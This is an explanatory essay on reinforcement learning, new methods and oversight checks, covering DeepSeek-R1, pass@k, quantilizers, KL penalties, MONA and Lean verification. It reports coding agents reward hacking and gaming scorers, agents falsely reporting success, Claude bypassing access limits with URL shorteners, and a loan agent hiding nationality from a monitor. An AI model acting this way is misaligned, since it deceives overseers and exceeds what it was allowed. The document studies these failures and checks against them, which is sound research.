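A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then often train it to imitate worked solutions to problems before they use reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without the worked solutions. The researchers argue that such solutions are slow to collect, introduce human biases and keep a model from performing better than its examples. They also thought copying human reasoning might prevent the model from finding better, less humanlike ways to solve problems.

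For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. It placed no conditions on the reasoning itself. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, measured here against the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

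Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, leaving out the format reward. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. Training can therefore strengthen a method only if the model sometimes finds it, possibly by combining steps familiar from other problems.

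The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are far above the human competitors' average.

The model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its own work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried alternative approaches. Nobody had trained it to do this with worked examples, which shows that people did not have to demonstrate careful reasoning in a separate stage of training. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step. People solve problems in these ways too, and the model had probably read many examples, so these habits do not show that it reasoned in a way unknown to people. Its least humanlike habit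 was mixing English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to read.

To make the reasoning more readable, the team trained another model, DeepSeek-R1. It began by imitating thousands of examples written in a more conversational, humanlike style. Further stages alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | Instruction-following test |
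|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 after imitating the examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| R1 after all stages | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

These results only partly support the idea that human examples limit a model. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME but much lower on the olympiad, and it followed instructions much better. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weak mathematics after the first stage to the small number of examples. They also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced its performance.

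R1-Zero's training included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which discouraged the model from diverging from a reference policy. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced that reference policy with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore limited how far the model could move within each 400 steps, but not how far it could end up after all 10,400 steps from the starting model, which was trained on human writing.

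### New methods or more likely ones

A model's accuracy can rise because it has learned a new method or because it has started to use an occasional method more often. To investigate which has happened, researchers let the model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The share of problems solved this way is called *pass@k*.

Suppose there are ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of them on any attempt. Afterwards, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its expected scores are:

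| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 60% |

Training has made the model more reliable, which makes it far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the original model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the original models did better when allowed many. The original models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets the limit on what the trained one can do.

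*Distillation* is a form of behaviour cloning that trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. In these experiments, it could add new ways of reasoning, but reinforcement learning did not, the reverse of what happened with many of the robots. However, the methods were new only to the imitating model, since its teacher already had them.

Results at large k can be misleading because a model can guess the right answer by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass several tests.

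It is also hard to define when an original model already contains a method. A language model gives almost every text some probability, however small. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps, and the original model takes each with a probability of 10%. It would produce the full solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 90%, the model will produce the solution about 35% of the time. Researchers could describe this either as only making existing steps more likely or as teaching the model to solve a problem it could not solve before. Similarly, AlphaGo used search to choose a move that it predicted almost no person would play.

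Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) argued that the models in such comparisons had not trained for long enough. It trained a language model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems and, as DeepSeek had done, periodically reset the reference policy for the KL penalty. The gains were generally largest where the original model was weakest, and on some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. This is better evidence of new ability than a rise in pass@1, though the model was small and had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one.

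*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point, here through a *curriculum*, which controls the difficulty of problems during training. Like practice near the end of the recording in *Montezuma's Revenge*, easier problems could give the model a first success to build on.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the training methods common in early 2025 mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. The results are not evidence of a permanent limit, because the outcome seems to depend on how long a model trains and whether its training problems are too hard for it.

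### Coding agents that scored without doing the task

Researchers were pleased when their agent found an unknown way to score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, have found ways to score that their users did not want.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of several models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled part of the timing system so that it appeared to run almost instantly. In another test, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer it gave would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the scoring program with one that always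 reported success.

The rate of reward hacking depended on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the agent could see the full scoring program there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR may have missed some cases on both sets.

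Some reward hacking happens because an agent has no concept of what its developers want. An agent playing a boat-racing game, for instance, has no concept of a race. This doesn't explain o3's behaviour well. METR showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 had produced and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

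Instructions made little difference. METR asked the model to solve one task in the intended way and told it not to cheat, but it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that would have real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR notes that it could probably tell this scenario was artificial.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for a higher score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. These people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did so. The comparison still suggests that the agents were not simply doing what most people would do. The tricks themselves were probably not new, since programmers often replace one function with another while testing their code, but the agents used them for a purpose that the people setting the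 task had not intended.

METR links this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which strengthens any strategy that earns a high reward, including cheating. The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so METR takes the cheating as a sign that they had learned to cheat during training, probably on similar tasks. This explanation is plausible, but METR could not test it directly without access to the training.

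Deciding what counts as cheating can also be difficult. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the computer, though none were stored there. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking. In other cases, an evaluator may need expert knowledge to tell a clever improvement from a trick that works only on the test.

Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed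 that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At these rates, a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would see dozens of severe cases a day.

### Working around restrictions

An agent can also complete its task by a route that its developers or a website's owners meant to close. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's model, Claude:

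- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used URL shorteners, services that create a short web address leading to a longer one, to get around limits in the tool it used to open web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

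Using a URL shortener to get past a blocked address and nudging a cube to make it easier to grasp are both ways around an obstacle to completing a task, but someone blocked the address deliberately. People also use URL shorteners to get past filters, and a model can learn about this from online text. It is therefore unclear from the four kinds of action whether Claude took its methods from human writing, found them through practice or combined the two.

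## How people can check a method that nobody demonstrated

Anthropic learned of Claude's workarounds only after Claude had used them. Developers would rather rule out harmful methods beforehand, and the most direct way is to train an agent only to imitate people. That would also rule out most useful new methods, so researchers have looked for checks that restrict agents less.

### Why copying people seems safe

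The true value of an action has two parts. U is the reward that the developers wrote, and I is everything that matters to people but is missing from that reward, such as scratches on a table. Suppose the people who do a task lose at most k on average through these hidden effects. An agent that takes each action exactly as often as they do also loses at most k on average, even if nobody knows what those effects are.

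The blog post *when to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee about them. An agent that favours an action more than people do might be favouring one with a disastrous hidden effect. The post also acknowledges that imitation can make an agent faster than people but not wiser.

The argument assumes that the agent copies the demonstrators exactly, which real agents don't do. A cloned policy drifts into situations that the demonstrators never reached, where the data don't show what a sensible person would do. The average loss k may also be large, because people drop things, cut corners and sometimes cheat. If an agent copies one person's carelessness and a company runs a million copies of that agent, the harm is multiplied.

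Habits that are harmless in different people can also become harmful when an agent combines them. Suppose one office worker downloads the customer database every morning and deletes it before leaving, and another emails the day's files to an outside partner every evening. An agent trained to copy both might download the database in the morning and email it to the partner in the evening.

### Choosing among the better things people do

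Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantilizer* as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a reward. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take and how often they take them. It ranks those actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring 10% of what people do.

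No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from people) / q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. No other strategy with the same limit on harm earns more reward.

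In a variation of the fictional example, a different group of people moves the box on a table that doesn't scratch. They lift it 90% of the time (reward 5), slide it 9.9% of the time (reward 7.5), and throw it 0.1% of the time. A throw takes one second, so it earns a reward of 9, but it also does 40 points of damage to the contents, which the developers forgot to include in the reward.

| Agent | Share of throws | Written reward | Hidden damage | True value |
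|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the people | 0.1% | 5.25 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 7.65 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Reward maximiser | 100% | 9 | 40 | −31 |

The quantilizer that uses the top 10% mostly slides the box and does better than the people. The one that uses the top 1% is worse than a plain copy. The developers could not use the written reward to choose between them, because it is higher for the worse agent. They would need some idea of how much hidden harm people do.

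The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if a person were acting. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must then generate and compare complete plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with human demonstrators. Each task had a deliberately flawed reward:

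- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive out of a valley to a finish line, but the reward was for being far to the right. The reward maximiser parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely, and Carey counted this as cheating.

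Carey built the quantilizers by cloning only the highest-scoring share of the recordings. By the intended measure, they beat the reward maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball, because hidden effects there could only be harmful. Where hidden effects can also be very good, a quantilizer may keep the hidden harms of human behaviour and lose the hidden benefits.

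A quantilizer can therefore make a rare human method common, as with sliding in the table above. If all the recordings show lifts, it will choose the best lifts.

### Where a KL penalty fails

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty, usually with a model trained to predict human text as the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gives much less protection than it seems to, because the reference policy is only an imitation of people.

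Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. An agent that matches the imitator perfectly will also take it 1% of the time and incur no penalty. The imitator is still a good model of people by the usual measure, which averages over what people do.

An ideal imitator makes this kind of error most in new situations. It has no record of what people do there, so it should keep many possibilities open, especially simple ones. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to people responding to some unprecedented event by pursuing the reward regardless of the consequences. An agent that does this after the event receives a total penalty of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, however long it continues. The penalty applies only once, when the agent switches to the new behaviour, because the imitator then predicts that the behaviour will continue.

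More data helps surprisingly little, because the recordings would have to cover every event that is simple to describe in order to close the gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events keep occurring for an extremely long time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Their proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, so they also tried a real one, the language model Mixtral. An agent played the teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned a reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

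With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Short turns also left room for more replies in the conversation. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of silence. With a budget of 10, it moved toward the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

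A budget of 10 allows behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral over the agent with the smaller budget 85% of the time and over the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

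The experiment shows an agent using up a modest budget on behaviour that people would hardly ever choose. The failure, a silent teacher, was mild, and the experiment did not test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. Mixtral is now an old model, and developers have since given some agents more freedom, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of asking a person for help. With high probability, limiting the agent's distance from this imitator also limits its distance from the people.

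The agent would need a person on call, though less often as it learned. Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when the paper appeared. It would also block good methods as readily as bad ones, because it only tests whether people might have done the same.

### Learning what demonstrators avoid

Another approach is to work out which rules the demonstrators were following and let the agent do anything else. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent already knows the ordinary goal, such as taking a short path. It then looks for things that people pursuing this goal would often do but that never appear in the recordings:

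1. Using the noisily rational model, calculate how often people would pass through each place, take each action or produce each effect if nothing were forbidden.
2. Set aside everything that appears in any recording.
3. Forbid whichever remaining item the model expected most often.
4. Recalculate with the new rule in place and repeat. Stop when another rule would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour.

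If a rule excludes behaviour to which the model had assigned a total probability of p, each recording becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. The method therefore favours rules that explain why behaviour the model rated as likely is missing from the recordings.

Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the ordinary goal from people crossing the empty room. The program found enough forbidden squares to make any path through the obstacle unlikely. It also forbade three squares that were not part of the obstacle.

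In simulation, such false rules were more common when there were few recordings or when the program added rules too easily. Without the stopping condition and the restriction to one simple rule at a time, the best explanation would always be that everything absent from the recordings is forbidden, so the agent would go back to copying the demonstrations.

A method will be missing from the recordings whether people avoided it out of habit or because of a rule. In the fictional box example, the probability of ten lifts is about 6 × 10⁻¹² without a rule against sliding and 1 with one, so the rule makes the recordings about 160 billion times as probable. The program would therefore forbid sliding even if the people lifted out of habit.

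Worse, the evidence for the rule gets stronger as the new method's advantage grows. If sliding and lifting were equally good, the same rule would make the recordings only 1,024 times as probable. An agent that learns rules this way is therefore most confident that a new method is forbidden when it would be a large improvement.

A program that infers rules from recordings of people can also miss real rules. In one simulated test, the program failed to find a ban on moving diagonally backwards, because people heading for the goal had no reason to move that way. An agent with a different body or a cleverer plan might have a reason to, and the ban would be missing from the rules it follows. A single recording that breaks a rule is also enough to make the program miss that rule.

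Later projects widened the range of tasks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same calculation. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), McPherson, Stocking and Sastry allow for uncertain outcomes and estimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts, since a cautious person may avoid places that are not forbidden. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous motion, including human movements. Telling a rule from a habit still takes outside information, such as a trial with a cloth on the table or an answer from the owner.

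### Approving steps in advance

A person can often judge a plan that they would not have thought of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this in a training method developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

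r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer expected each step to help.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an early step sets up a later payoff. Suppose an agent can lose 1 point now by blocking a camera and collect 10 undeserved points later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 9 points, so the agent learns to take it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no use in blocking the camera gives no approval, so the step is worth −1, even if the overseer doesn't realise it is part of a trick.

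Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments. None of the agents learned from human demonstrations, and a program or another language model oversaw them.

A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a programming problem, wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on the researchers' own tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the researchers' tests. Both results held across ten training runs.

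The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the researchers' made-up data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained in the ordinary way still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as an honest reviewer could, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

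In a small grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead covered the camera with one block and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended. Moderate errors in the approval did little harm, but when the approval was very poor, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all.

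In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, so the penalty may not have caused the hiding. They also built a fourth environment, an auction, in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion between agents. The agents never settled into collusion, so the auction could not test whether MONA prevents it.

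MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent may also learn to make a step sound more useful than it is. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge properly.

### What advance approval gives up

Now suppose that the 10 later points come from a brilliant plan instead of a blocked camera. If the overseer doesn't see the point of the first step, it is again worth −1, and the agent will not take it. The method therefore removes good ideas as well as tricks when nobody understands them. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. Strong players first thought it was a mistake, so they would be unlikely to have approved it in advance.

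Giving up such a move makes no sense in Go, where the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the developers want. It may make sense when the reward is unreliable, because a strange plan with a high score could be either a discovery or a way of fooling the scorer.

MONA still leaves an agent more room than imitation does to find new methods. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the result an expert would get by taking over after it, the agent scores at least as well as the expert on the written reward. The agent can choose a better step than the expert would have chosen, as long as the expert could see where it leads. Overseers can also learn to recognize more good steps, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions might afterwards have approved some moves that they would once have rejected.

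Approval can fail to prevent reward hacking if the overseer sees what happens next. To improve the approval in the loan environment, the researchers tried basing it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent soon learned to slip the nationality into the text for that copy to use, and the reward hacking returned.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead, because people could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They expected MONA to become useful once agents could do serious damage that nobody would detect.

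### Checking the result instead of the route

In some fields, people can accept a result without understanding how an agent found it. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes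 a shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, and further computer checks that confirmed the result.

Nobody had demonstrated this proof, and nobody had to approve its steps in advance. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a strange step that it accepts is harmless. People only had to check that the final statement, with its definitions, was the Riemann hypothesis. This check still matters because an agent that could change the definitions could prove something easier, much as o3 changed the meaning of "equals" in one of METR's tests.

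A moved box has no such checker. Nobody has written down everything the owner would count as a good delivery. A camera can confirm that the box is in the right place, but it can't see the scratch under the box, and a cracked cup inside may go unnoticed for weeks. There is also no complete set of rules that a computer could use to deduce how this box will behave on this table. And while a failed proof wastes only computing time, a failed delivery has already damaged something by the time anyone inspects it.

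Checking results works best when people can state exactly what they want and can run the check before the agent's actions take effect. Changing a website only partly meets these conditions. A developer can state that a page must never show one customer's address to another, and a computer may be able to prove that the code meets this requirement. Other requirements, such as not confusing elderly customers, are hard to state that precisely. An agent working on a live site can also do things that no later check will undo, such as sending an email or submitting a form.

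### Robots that do what their users expect

People who work next to a robot can step in before it does something harmful only if they can tell what it will do next. In *Imagining In-distribution States* (2024), Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues studied people who wanted to use a robot's skill for a new purpose. The researchers had trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, to carry a cup without spilling. Eighteen participants watched it carry a cup of beads to three places. Each then controlled the rotation of the robot's wrist while the robot moved the cup along a row of five containers, which stood for flowers. The aim was to "water" the flowers by pouring the beads evenly into the containers.

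Here the person supplied the new method, and the robot had never practised with a tilted cup. The participants tried three versions of the robot, in varying order:

- The unaltered robot followed its trained policy, which gave erratic movements once the cup tipped. It often moved away from the flowers.
- The stopping robot halted whenever beads were spilling.
- The third version detected when it was in an unfamiliar situation. It then chose its movement as if it were in the most similar situation from its normal runs, so it kept carrying the cup along the row.

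The participants rated the third robot closest to their expectations, followed by the stopping robot and then the unaltered one. The researchers measured performance by how many grams of beads the five containers fell short of an even pour. By this measure, the third robot did much better than the unaltered one and slightly better than the stopping one. It was also faster than both. Across the trials, people poured more accurately when the robot had behaved as they expected.

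This correlation does not show that meeting expectations caused the better pouring. A robot that moves steadily along the row is also physically better suited to watering flowers evenly. Participants gave their ratings after seeing how well the pouring went, which may have influenced the ratings. Some people also learned to work with the less predictable robots. Five of the 18 found they could wait until the unaltered robot was near the end of the row and pour as it drifted back.

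The third robot was predictable because it ignored the spill. That was right for watering flowers, but if the cup had held hot coffee and tipped by accident, the robot that stopped would have been safer. Predictable behaviour helps people notice and prevent harm, but it can still be harmful. A robot that does only what its users have seen also won't use a better method unless someone first shows it to them and they come to expect it.

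### The same slide on two tables

Suppose the ten people in the fictional example all lifted the box, and the developers left scratches out of the reward. The agent has to move the box across two tables. Sliding is simply faster on the steel table, but on the polished wood table it leaves a scratch that makes it worse than lifting. An ideal check would allow sliding on steel and stop it on wood.

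| Check | Steel table | Wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer based on the ten recordings | lifts | lifts |
| KL penalty towards a clone of the recordings | slides if the penalty is weak | slides if the penalty is weak |
| Rules inferred from the recordings | lifts | lifts |
| Approval in advance | slides if the overseer sees that it is faster | lifts if the overseer thinks of scratches |
| Inspection of the result | slides | slides, and the inspector may find the scratch |
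| Behaviour that matches what users have seen | lifts | lifts |

The checks that rely on past human behaviour give the same result for both tables, because the recordings contain nothing about the difference between them. These checks would have prevented the scratch, but they would also have ruled out the faster method on steel. A weak KL penalty allows the slide on both tables, so it would not have prevented the scratch.

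A person who approves methods in advance or inspects results afterward can tell the two tables apart because they know something about wood and steel. Approval comes before the damage, but it would have blocked move 37 and perhaps the simulated robot's method of flipping a drawer into its cabinet. Inspection would have allowed both, but it comes too late to save the first wooden table and misses any harm the inspector does not look for.

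Developers can reduce these faults by letting the agent try the slide on scrap wood and inspecting the wood before they decide whether to approve the method. Simulators with inaccurate friction have misled robots before, so the trial has to resemble the real job. Judging by the loan experiment, an agent that is also rewarded according to the inspector's verdicts may learn to leave scratches where the inspector does not look. It is safer to use the verdicts to accept or reject a finished method than to train the agent on them.
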